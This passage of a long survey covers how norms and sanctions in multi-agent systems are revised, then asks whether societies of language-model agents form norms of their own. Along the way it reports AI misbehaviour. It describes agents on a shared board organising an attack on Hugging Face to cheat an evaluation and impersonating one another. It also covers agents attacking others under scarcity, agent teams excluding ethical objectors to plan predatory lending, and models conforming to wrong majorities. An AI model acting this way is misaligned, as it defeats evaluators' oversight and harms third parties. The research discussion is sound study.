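Some effects are hard to reverse, even formally. If the taxi company lost a contract because of the fine, refunding the 60 does not bring the contract back, and legal systems often leave final court judgments in place. Repeal can also leave cases pending. If a camera recorded a second taxi in March but nobody had processed the case by June, the council needs a transitional rule to determine whether the fine is still due.

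### Adjusting fines until the road works

These theories describe how an edit changes a set of rules, but not whether the edit will achieve anything. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) built a supervisor that tests this by trial. It changes only the sanctions and leaves the wording of the norms alone.

Their example is a two-lane ring road on which cars drive in a circle. The city council wants short trips and few halted cars, and has one norm on maximum speed and another on minimum distance between cars. The supervisor works in a loop:

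1. It records the conditions on the road, whether cars obeyed each norm, and whether the road met each objective.
2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model that stores how probable each outcome is given the conditions and the norms obeyed or violated.
3. If the probability of meeting the objectives is below a target, it picks the conditions in which the road does worst and works out whether violations of each norm should rise or fall there.
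4. It estimates how many drivers would be willing to pay each possible sanction, and chooses new sanctions that should move violations the right way.
5. It enforces the new sanctions and starts again.

A norm may do harm when everyone obeys it. A speed limit that is too low, for instance, can slow all the traffic on a road. The supervisor therefore can't just set every sanction so high that nobody breaks a norm.

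The fourth step depends on what each type of driver will pay. In the experiments, "brave rich" drivers paid up to 2 to break a norm and "brave middle-class" drivers up to 1. "Brave poor" and "cautious" drivers paid nothing. These limits put a ceiling on the share of drivers with a reason to break a norm:

| Sanction | Even mix of the four types | 75% cautious | 75% brave rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
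| 1 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road meets its objectives 80 per cent of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 50 per cent when they don't. In an even mix with a sanction of 1, up to half the drivers speed. If half do, the road meets its objectives 65 per cent of the time. A council that wants 72 per cent needs no more than about 27 per cent of drivers to speed. A sanction of 2 limits speeding to at most 25 per cent of drivers, so the road is predicted to meet its objectives at least 72.5 per cent of the time.

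The estimate in the second step is a correlation, so it can mislead. A traffic jam forces cars below the speed limit, so the records will show drivers obeying the limit on a road full of halted cars. The network accounts for the number of cars on the road and whether there is an obstacle, but a jam with any other cause could make the speed limit look harmful.

### The traffic experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the supervisor in a traffic simulator. They ran 12 experiments, combining the three populations in the table with four pairs of norms. Each pair set a speed limit of 3 or 8 metres per second and a minimum distance of 1 or 2 metres. Each norm could carry a sanction of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gave 16 combinations for each set of road conditions. With two sets of conditions, a quiet road with an obstacle and a busy road without one, there were 16² = 256 possible configurations.

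The number of configurations that reached the target ranged from 3 to 96 of the 256. The researchers compared six strategies for choosing the next sanctions and started each one from every configuration. Two of the strategies illustrate the main difference. The simplest, called naive synergy, works out only whether violations of each norm should rise or fall. The most exact, called n-CPT sensitivity analysis, calculates how much they should change and does so for both norms together. The table shows the average number of revisions each needed, next to a calculated figure for a search that tries the configurations in random order without repeating any:

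| Configurations that reached the target | Random order (calculated) | Direction only | Exact amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 256 | 63 | 21 | 12 |
| 4 of 256 | 50 | 33 | 8 |
| 6 of 256 | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 96 of 256 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The exact strategy was most useful when good configurations were rarest. Some of its searches were much longer than average, though, and one in the hardest experiment took 162 revisions. When good configurations were common, the learning hardly helped.

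The paper overstates the advantage by saying that a blind search would explore 98.8 per cent of the configurations in the hardest experiment. With 3 good configurations among 256, a random search without repeats finds the first one after 257/4, or about 64, tries on average, which is 25 per cent of the configurations. The supervisor's best strategy is still about five times as fast as random search in that experiment.

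The worst strategy on average also calculated exact amounts, but for one norm at a time. It calculated how much violations of the speed limit should change if nothing else changed, did the same for the safety distance, and then changed both sanctions at once. In the hardest experiment it needed 52 revisions on average. The two norms, like the three rules about loaded robots, had to be changed with each other in mind.

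All these results assume that the supervisor sees every violation, knows what each type of driver will pay, and faces drivers whose preferences never change. Even with perfect knowledge of preferences, the supervisor can set a higher sanction than it needs, because the table of ceilings shows how many drivers might break a norm, not how many will. If 30 per cent of drivers currently speed and the ceiling is above 30 per cent for every sanction except the highest, the supervisor will choose the highest, although a milder one might have been enough.

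### Rewriting the prohibition itself

Sometimes the rule itself is at fault, and no sanction can fix it. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) therefore revise the content of prohibitions, without any information about what agents prefer.

Each prohibition has a condition that activates it, a state that it forbids and a deadline at which it expires. For example, "a car that enters kilometre 2 of the motorway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7". The method starts from records of complete journeys, each labelled good or bad. A perfect prohibition would forbid all the bad journeys and allow all the good ones. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so the method looks for a better rule rather than a perfect one.

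The method first generates candidate rules by making each part of the existing rule more or less specific. The rule becomes weaker if it applies to fewer vehicles, forbids only higher speeds or expires sooner, and stricter with the opposite changes. The method can also combine the two, for example by lowering the speed limit but applying it only to lorries. It takes the new values from the recorded journeys. It then selects the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of journeys the rule sorts correctly.

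The researchers ran 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre stretch of motorway, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed rule. Three-quarters of the drivers always complied and the rest ignored the rule. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. On average, the original rules correctly classified 54 per cent of journeys as good or bad. This was only slightly better than a rule that forbade nothing, which would have scored about 53 per cent because that share of journeys was good. Weakening the rules raised accuracy to 56 per cent, tightening them raised it to 75 per cent, and altering them freely raised it to 78 per cent.

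The revised rules did just as well, scoring 78 per cent, on the quarter of journeys that the researchers held back from each simulation for testing. But on journeys from a separate simulation with no rule in force, the original rules scored 50 per cent and the revised ones only 59. The original rules had shaped the traffic from which the method learned, so the revised rules partly fitted behaviour that would not continue without the original rules. This matters for any system that rewrites its own rules, because each rewrite changes the behaviour that justified it. The percentages measure only how well a rule sorts journeys that have already happened. The researchers did not enforce the revised rules to check whether emissions or travel times fell.

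Data collected under a bad rule can even lead the method to change the rule in the wrong direction. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it causes a jam. Every journey obeys the limit but is still bad, so the records contain only bad conduct that the rule allows. The method will then make the rule stricter, although the road needs a higher limit. To avoid this, Dell’Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several different rules, or under none.

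A second set of simulations compared revising a speed rule and a distance rule separately with revising them as a pair. An average of 690 good journeys per 1,500 vehicles complied with both original rules. Separate revision reduced this to 641, because a journey that one new rule allowed might break the other. Joint revision raised it slightly, to 695, but also allowed more bad journeys than separate revision did, 355 compared with 207. The original rules had allowed 688 bad journeys.

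### Changes that designers plan and agents request

A supervisor that learns from data needs time and many observations. If designers can foresee the circumstances in which a norm should change, they can program the change in advance. Nick Tinnemeier, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer proposed a language for this in *Programming Norm Change* (2010). A change rule specifies a situation, the norms to withdraw when it arises and the norms to put in their place. In the office building, a rule might withdraw a ban on the east ramp whenever the lift breaks down.

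The language separates a general norm from the instances it has already created. Suppose robots must deliver each parcel within ten minutes, and the manager extends this to fifteen when the lift fails. Changing the general norm affects only later parcels. A robot already on its way has an instance with the old deadline, and will be late unless a second rule changes that instance too. For each change rule, the designer has to decide whether to change existing instances as well, a choice similar to the one between repeal and annulment.

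Agents have no say when a norm change is programmed or made by a central supervisor. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) argue that agents should have a say, partly because they may notice a problem long before an outside observer does. They cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose principles for managing shared resources include letting those affected by rules help make them.

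In their framework, an agent files a request with a synthesiser, a special agent that knows the system's goals and watches over some of its members. An agent can give four grounds for a request:

- Obeying the current norms leads to a conflict.
- The agent keeps finding that breaking a norm is the rational choice.
- A new or revised norm could produce a better outcome.
- A norm stands in the agent's way, for example by forbidding a more efficient method.

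The request states the context and the reason, and may include a draft. The synthesiser writes the norm or amendment, because an ordinary agent usually knows too little about the rest of the system. The synthesisers then vote, and a final authority called the Oracle must approve the result before it enters the rule file. On this account, a norm has emerged only when enough agents have adopted it.

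The second ground is that a request can include information that a record of violations leaves out. The norm-aware commuter described earlier may travel without a ticket every day because the fine is cheaper. An inspector's records would show only the occasions when it was caught, whereas in a request the commuter would explain its calculation. A request also lets an agent press for reform without the open violation that civil disobedience requires. But the framework comes from a position paper with no experiments, and it assumes that agents have a reason to report, which a commuter that profits from a weak fine does not.

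In an earlier design, called AOCMAS, supervisors initiate changes to the norms. These assistant agents each watch a cluster of ordinary agents. When they see a problem, they look for a stored solution, and if they find none, they vote on new regulations. Morris-Martin and colleagues kept the voting but made their synthesisers wait for requests from ordinary agents.

A language model could do a synthesiser's drafting, since it can read a complaint in plain English and propose new wording. Checking the draft against the existing rules would be harder. A program can prove that two rules conflict if they are written in a formal language, but a language model can only judge whether two sentences do. Even if it judges correctly, the system also needs a way to replace the older rule. The café agents of Ren and colleagues lacked one, so in the terms of belief revision, the agents could expand their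 set of norms but not revise it.

### Whether agents would keep a new rule

A draft norm can be consistent, popular and well supported by data, and still fail because each agent gains by ignoring it. To address this, Javier Morales and colleagues developed a method in 2017 for generating norms that are evolutionarily stable, a concept from evolutionary game theory. A norm is evolutionarily stable if a few agents that follow a different rule can't do better than the rest and spread.

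Write E(x, y) for the average payoff to an agent that follows rule x when it meets one that follows rule y. Rule x is stable if, for every alternative y, one of these holds:

- E(x, x) > E(y, x), so a deviant does worse against the majority.
- E(x, x) = E(y, x) and E(x, y) > E(y, y), so a deviant does equally well against the majority but worse against its own kind.

The "keep left" rule passes the test, but the rule that empty robots back out of a narrow corridor passes only if the average penalty for refusing exceeds 1, which is the loss a robot avoids by refusing. A designer can therefore use the test to work out, before a new norm is enforced, how large a sanction it needs.

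Morales and colleagues applied the idea to whole sets of norms, because traffic situations affect one another. A rule that clears one junction may cause a jam at the next, so a norm that looks stable in isolation may not survive as part of a set. Their method uses simulations to find situations where agents conflict, then runs an evolutionary process in which agents copy norms that work well. The sets that remain are effective and stable in the simulation. This happens before the norms take effect, which avoids trying out bad rules on a running system but requires the simulation to be accurate.

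A stable norm can be worse than an alternative, since "keep left" passes the test even when keeping right would be better for everyone. The test also covers only a few deviants at a time, so a committed minority above the critical mass can still overturn a stable norm.

### Targets, gaming and the price of change

Every method that learns from outcomes needs somebody to decide which outcomes are good. In the ring-road experiment the city council decides, and in the motorway experiment an unspecified evaluator provides labels that the method treats as true. These decisions can determine who bears the burden of the rules. Lorries emit more carbon dioxide than cars, and the motorway rules may refer to vehicle type. The accuracy score does not include fairness. If most of the journeys labelled bad are by lorries, the most accurate rule may restrict lorries, whatever the council thinks about the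 delivery of goods.

A similar problem is easier to see in the ring-road method. With a sanction of 2, only rich drivers still choose to speed. If the road works best when a quarter of drivers speed, the supervisor will find and keep that sanction, in effect selling rich drivers permission to speed. A council might accept this for a toll lane but not for a safety rule.

Agents that understand the system can also try to influence it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could ask drivers on entry how much they are willing to pay. The supervisor never considers a sanction more than 1 above the highest amount it thinks anyone would pay. If all the rich drivers said they would pay at most 1, the supervisor would try sanctions only up to 2, which they could afford. This works only if they all lie, because the supervisor would consider a sanction of 3 again if even one of them answered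 honestly.

Misleading the Bayesian network takes more effort. Suppose it has 1,000 records of drivers obeying the speed limit, and the road met its objectives in 800 of them, but in only half of the records of drivers speeding. Drivers who want the sanction lowered could obey the limit while blocking traffic in other ways. They would need to add more than 600 failures before obeying looked worse than speeding. That is hard for a few cars on a busy road, but easier on a quiet one or while the network has few records.

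Frequent revision also causes losses, because agents must learn each new rule and rebuild their plans around it. Suppose the best available rule would save each robot 0.1 per meeting, but each rule change loses each robot 5 in jams while the fleet adjusts. If the supervisor finds that rule in one change, the robots recover their losses after 50 meetings. If it takes twelve changes, and the first eleven bring no benefit, the robots need 600 meetings. The count of revisions in the traffic experiment does not include these losses.

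Rapid change also makes a rule harder to evaluate, because the records describe agents that are still adjusting to it. A newcomer that learns norms by observation may infer one that has already been dropped. A supervisor can reduce both problems by waiting a minimum period between revisions, although this keeps bad rules in force for longer. It can also change only the norms that affect the objectives most, which Dell'Anna and colleagues propose for systems where each revision is costly.

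## Whether societies of language models have norms of their own

It is harder to identify why language-model agents behave alike when they have no written rule to follow. Suppose ten such agents schedule a building's deliveries by messaging one another, and after a week every request begins with thanks. Agents that left out the thanks may have waited longer for a reply and learned to include it, which would make the thanks a norm of this society. Or each agent may have thanked the others from the start, out of a habit that the model behind all ten picked up in training from polite human writing.

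An operator who wanted shorter messages could end the norm by making agents answer blunt requests as quickly as polite ones. This would not change the habit; that would take new instructions or retraining.

### Three tests

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge, November 2026) proposes a way to tell such cases apart without knowing how the agents work inside. It adapts a framework that Westra and colleagues (2024) developed for animals, which may have norms without thinking about them as people do.

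On this definition, a norm is a regularity in a community's behaviour that the members maintain socially, and similar communities could have settled on a different one. Members can maintain a regularity only if they can affect one another and each has a stake through which others can reward or punish it. A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. For example, an agent has a stake in its reputation if it behaves differently when its reputation is under threat, whether or not it feels anything.

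The definition leads to three tests:

| Test | What the experimenter does | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| **Regularity** | Measures whether members' behaviour becomes more alike | There is nothing to explain |
| **Social maintenance** | Stops agents from affecting one another's stakes, and checks whether the regularity disappears | The surroundings or earlier training may be producing it |
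| **Multiple equilibria** | Repeats the run under similar conditions, and checks whether groups settle on different behaviours | The structure of the interaction fixes the outcome |

For the delivery agents, the second test would mean answering every request equally fast, with or without thanks. The third would mean starting many new groups, and the thanks would fail this test if the agents in every group ended up thanking one another.

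The definition covers conventions as well as social norms. It would count keeping left in the corridor as a norm, because robots lower each other's payoffs when some keep left and others keep right, and another fleet could have settled on keeping right.

### Regularities that outlast their enforcement

People keep following some rules after everyone has stopped enforcing them, so a regularity that survives the second test may still be a norm. Anagnou and Salge count it as one if members of the same community maintained it earlier. By that criterion, cooperation would be a norm among the simulated agents that had internalised it and kept cooperating after punishment became impossible.

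If the community never maintained the regularity, the environment may produce it, as when animals gather at the only water hole. It may also have been maintained somewhere else, which Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity. The delivery agents' thanks might be an example, since people have long rewarded politeness in one another and the model reproduces that politeness.

The second test therefore requires a history as well as an experiment, and the experiment must run long enough to show whether a habit fades. In the widened corridor, the habit of keeping left faded slowly after it had lost its purpose, and an experimenter who stopped too soon would wrongly conclude that it was permanent.

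It is harder to decide where a community ends. Developers fine-tune language models by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Anagnou and Salge count this as social maintenance, but only during training. Once developers deploy the model, the rewards stop, and the agents that now show the behaviour have never rewarded or punished one another for it. They contrast this with a child who learns a norm by imitation after people have stopped enforcing it, because the child still belongs to the community that once enforced it and could do so again.

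That answer is less clear when an operator watches deployed agents and retrains or removes those that misbehave. The definition allows for communities that mix people and machines, so the answer can depend on whether the experimenter counts the operator as a member. If so, the trained habit is a norm that the operator still maintains.

### A trading race and a price agreement

High-speed trading firms profit by reacting to price changes before their rivals do. A dedicated fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip for a signal from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Firms converge on the highest speed that technology allows, so this race for speed passes the first test. It also passes the second, because a firm invests in speed only while its rivals' speed threatens its profits. Budish and colleagues (2015), whose analysis Anagnou and Salge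 use, argue that the race would end if markets replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions, which process orders in batches.

The race fails the third test. Every market with continuous trading produces one, and if all firms held back, their restraint would last only until one of them invested, since no firm can punish another for being fast. The firms' effects on one another keep the behaviour going, but the market's design allows only one result. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

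Pricing algorithms can punish one another. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues described earlier, identical runs ended at different prices, so the algorithms pass the third test. The price wars that followed price cuts are good evidence that they also pass the second, although a direct test would stop the algorithms from reacting to one another's prices and check whether prices fell. By this definition the algorithms have a norm, even though they have no concept of a fair price.

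The environment often limits which norms a society can adopt without determining which one it adopts. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but not the size of the shares.

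Awkwardly, the third test counts rules that every society adopts as social scaffolding rather than norms. If all human communities forbade and punished killing a neighbour without provocation, the ban would be scaffolding. A defender of the test could reply that communities differ in which killings they excuse, much as villages differ in how they divide a crop. But the same difficulty arises in the naming game, where the outcome stops varying in large groups. Anagnou and Salge accept that a convention can be a norm in a small group and social scaffolding in a large one, even if the same agents maintain it in the same way. The test separates arbitrary rules from inevitable ones, and some people will want to call both kinds norms.

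### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

Rewards and punishments only work on an agent that has something to gain or lose, and a language model has no body to keep alive. Anagnou and Salge describe two ways it can still come to act as if something matters to it.

A stake that comes from the prompt lasts only while the relevant text is in the model's context. The points in the naming game were such a stake, as was the instruction in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game to finish with as many units as possible. Since the experimenters chose these goals, much of what followed was predictable from the payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms when somebody gives them a stake, but show little about the norms they would form otherwise.

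Training can also give a model a stake that it carries into every conversation. For example, fine-tuning on human approval can leave a model acting as if pleasing the user mattered, even when the user cannot reward it. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, can pass on tendencies found in that text, such as going along with a group. Nobody adds these stakes on purpose, so researchers have to discover them afterwards.

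Under ordinary instructions, an agent's aims often come from both its prompt and its training. A company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training inclines it to help the supplier's agent too. Neither aim has a score, so the prompt alone doesn't settle which one the agent will put first. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing agents given such loosely worded instructions with agents given an explicit payoff for the same task. The difference would show which tendencies came from the model's training. Testing the model from before and after fine-tuning would then help locate the stage of training responsible.

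Some evidence already comes from experiments without payoffs. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between products, research papers and films based on short descriptions. The models preferred items whose descriptions a language model had written, and did so more often than human raters. Anagnou and Salge treat this as a sign of an inherited stake. The result shows a preference, but they define a stake as something that changes an agent's behaviour when others threaten it, and the experiment involved no threats.

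### Conformity to people who aren't there

Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted Asch's conformity experiments to text. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it the same wrong answer from every other participant. The model often switched to the wrong answer, especially when the majority was larger or the model was less certain. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions conformed less than the versions without that training. The drop was sharp for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but slight for Mistral and Qwen2, whose original versions had conformed little. This suggests that the tendency comes from pre-training.

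Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, report similar results for models that judge images. They also ran the tests, mentioned earlier, in which models gave more weight to "judges" than to "chatbots". In such experiments, people's conformity levels off after they see about three or four wrong answers, with error rates of 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the models continued to conform more as the number rose to ten, and some ended up wrong almost every time. In one model that they examined closely, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and almost disappeared when half were.

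In all these experiments, the model's behaviour moves towards the group's, which meets the first test. The experiments fail the second test because the other participants are lines of text that can't react to what the model does. The model conforms by emulating a regularity that people enforced on one another and that it learned from their writing.

Whether a model's conformity could become the basis of a norm depends on why the model conforms. A person may follow a group because the others probably know better, or because disagreeing might make them unpopular, and only the second reason gives the others any power. Zhu and colleagues mostly asked questions with correct answers, so their results can't distinguish between these reasons.

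Bito and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of information from that of social pressure. They put models in a simulated meeting to vote on a question with no correct answer, after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Models conformed more if the others were said to have extra information. Five of the six models also responded to social pressure, conforming more if the ballot carried their name, if the vote would count in a performance review, or if they would go on working with the same colleagues. Bellina and colleagues likewise found that most of their models conformed more when their answers were public than when they were private.

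These results are the best evidence that language models inherit a sensitivity to what others think of them. But the colleagues and the review existed only in the prompt. A model may respond to a description of social pressure as a character in a story would, and still ignore a real agent that refuses to work with it. Anagnou and Salge propose next putting the same models in a group whose members can actually reward and punish disagreement.

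Evidence that models act to preserve themselves is weaker. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a simulated world and told them that they would die if their energy fell below zero. The agents were not instructed to survive, but they reproduced, and many abandoned a task that required crossing a lethal zone. Only 33 per cent of GPT-4o agents completed the task, and the share was similar for several other models. When resources were extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents at rates that reached over 80 per cent.

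Anagnou and Salge interpret this as something like a stake in survival, which models pick up from writing in which death is bad. But the prompt mentioned death, so training wasn't the only influence. Avoiding a lethal zone also isn't a norm if each agent would avoid it alone. In another simulation, by Takata and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o agents visiting the "El Farol Bar" began using shared hashtags, and some left when it was crowded. But the bar is a famous problem in game theory, and the model may have recognised it. Changing the name to "Bar" made no difference, but this doesn't rule out recognition, because the structure of the problem stayed the same.

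### Shared names in open settings

Researchers can avoid giving agents a stake by studying ones that have no payoff table. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026), which Andrea Baronchelli co-wrote, traced new names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, short names did better than long ones.

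Those few successful names pass the first test. The third is harder to judge, because agents that all call a round object "the ball" may only be drawing on the same training. In follow-up experiments, however, the objects had no distinguishing features and independent populations still settled on different labels, so those labels pass the third test.

The second test remains open. Agents can come to share names just by copying the ones they see, even if using a different name would put them at no disadvantage. An experiment could check this by replacing every coined name with a full description before delivering the message. An agent with a private name for a tool would then be understood as well as any other. If agents stopped sharing names, the need to be understood must have been keeping the shared names in use.

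Copying may well be the whole explanation in some cases. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents that edited a public wiki and had to choose usernames without instructions about what to pick. Most built them from capitalised pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12". The 1,201 usernames contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. This pattern is reproduced by a simple model in which each newcomer assembles a name from three pieces, usually copying each from one of the last thirty names and occasionally inventing a new one. Copying also explains why pages were consistent internally but differed from one another. Because a population can pass the first and third tests by copying alone, the second test is essential.

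Baronchelli (2026), in the essay *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, discusses two cases in which stakes are easier to see. The first is Emergence World, an experiment with eight small populations of agents. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. In one population, "the ledger remembers" came to mean that past actions would count against an agent. This warning makes sense only among agents that act as if their record matters. But the experimenters ran each world once, so nobody knows whether another run would have produced a different warning, or none.

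In the second case, agents found a shared message board while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, the agents developed rules for sharing files and resources, and words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" began to influence what agents did. After some agents impersonated others, a few began signing their messages cryptographically. Some used the board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on the evaluation. Investigators found that some agents recognised the attack as wrong but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

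These agents shared rules and reacted to one another's conduct, so the message board is a better candidate for a norm than a popular username. The record of a single incident can't show whether it meets the second or third test. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs from deployed systems to reconstruct an earlier moment and replay it with a change. For the message board, researchers might remove the effect of "VETO" and see whether agents still respected it.

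### Different worlds and one large network

An earlier Emergence World experiment shows why runs that end differently may still not pass the third test. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) describes five worlds with the same starting prompts, four of which each ran on a single model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none. Because the worlds used different models, they don't count as repeated runs under similar conditions, and the difference could come entirely from training.

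In the fifth world, which mixed the models, the Claude agents did commit crimes, so their conduct evidently depended on their surroundings as well as their training. They may have imitated the other agents, retaliated against them or run short of energy. Of these explanations, only retaliation would suggest that the agents were enforcing a norm.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a much larger sample. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). As in human online communities, activity was very uneven and interest in posts faded over time. Unlike in those communities, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

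These regularities describe the whole network and don't show that its members behave alike. A very uneven distribution of activity means that they behave differently. To show that a norm exists, researchers would need to find a behaviour that agents share, such as a way of greeting newcomers, and then examine how others treat agents that omit it. Moltbook agents seem to adapt little to those they interact with, which makes such a norm less likely.

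If communities within a network developed different customs, researchers could compare them in place of repeated runs. But the communities might differ because agents that already write alike join the same one. The title of *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes agent communities' distinct ways of writing to attraction. If that means agents join others who write like them, the differences are evidence of sorting, not of customs that members teach or enforce.

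Simulated networks avoid this problem because researchers can rerun them. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a world of 50 agents that have memories but no set goals and can talk on three platforms. Researchers can rerun the whole world and save the agents' states along the way, as the second and third tests require. Any feature that appeared in every run would fail the third test, even if it arose from social interaction.

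### Teams that act less ethically than their members

If language-model agents maintain norms, those norms may lead them to act less ethically than each agent would alone. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a 2026 study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client whose profits conflicted with other people's wellbeing, and the other two were software projects with a similar conflict. Across the tasks, teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics.

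The gap was especially wide when a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It refused to target the most profitable customers, which it judged to be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team running the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It planned to find customers in low-income areas and sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance.

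Shen and colleagues noticed that agents unconcerned with ethics ignored emails from agents that raised ethical objections, or left those agents out of later conversations. Narrow focus may explain this. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web search or financial projections, concentrated on those jobs. In the software teams, each agent solved its own part of the problem and none kept track of the ethical goal. An agent occupied in this way may ignore an objection without meaning to discourage future ones. This explanation is simpler than a sanction enforcing a norm against raising ethical objections, which is what the behavior would look like among people.

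On the loan task, the teams' behaviour was regular enough to pass the first test, because their results clustered together, well apart from the single agents'. The second test is undecided. Researchers could run it by requiring every agent to read and answer every objection and preventing agents from dropping one another from conversations. If the objectors then became more outspoken and the plans more ethical, exclusion was probably sustaining the behaviour. If the objectors had never softened their emails, exclusion wasn't affecting anything they had a stake in.

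The teams probably fail the third test. Changing how a team was organised had little effect, and teams running Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, which suggests that dividing up the work tends to push teams in one direction. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. It was also smaller with models from other companies, which had a lower ethical starting point. Training therefore had more influence than team structure. None of these results show similar teams settling on opposite customs.

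### Whether a norm needs a sense of "ought"

Many researchers would object to calling any of this a norm. Michael Tomasello, for example, emphasises shared intentions, in which people see themselves as doing something together. Sripada and Stich think people must be motivated to follow and enforce a norm for its own sake. Bicchieri's definition, set out earlier, requires beliefs about what others think one ought to do.

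The best argument for this view comes from the pricing algorithms. When one of them cuts its price and the others start a price war, none of them regards the cut as wrong. Each makes the response that has earned it the most. People who share a norm, by contrast, can excuse a violation that someone couldn't help, apply the rule to a situation where nobody has yet punished anyone, complain that a punishment was unfair, and distinguish a fine from a fee. A definition that covers both a shared sense of obligation and a system of mutual threats may miss what distinguishes norms from incentives.

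Anagnou and Salge reply that a search for human psychology can find norms only where machines resemble people, and that they may not resemble people much. They would first establish that a group maintains a rule and then investigate how. Their behavioural definition doesn't exclude human-like norms, because an agent that understands obligation would still pass their tests. The definition is also useful when psychology doesn't matter. For example, a regulator who wants to break up a price agreement between programs needs to know what keeps prices high, but doesn't need to know whether the programs feel bound by the agreement.

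The reply is less convincing where understanding matters in its own right. An institution that distinguishes excuses from justifications has to know whether an agent broke a rule intentionally, and it can't learn this from the fact that the agent avoids penalties. Still, the abilities that people have and the pricing algorithms lack are visible in behaviour, so researchers can test for them too. They could let a group of agents establish a rule, then have one agent break it for a new reason, such as an emergency. Agents that only react to violations would punish it as usual. If the group spared it but still punished agents that broke the rule without a reason, the group would be responding to more than the violation.
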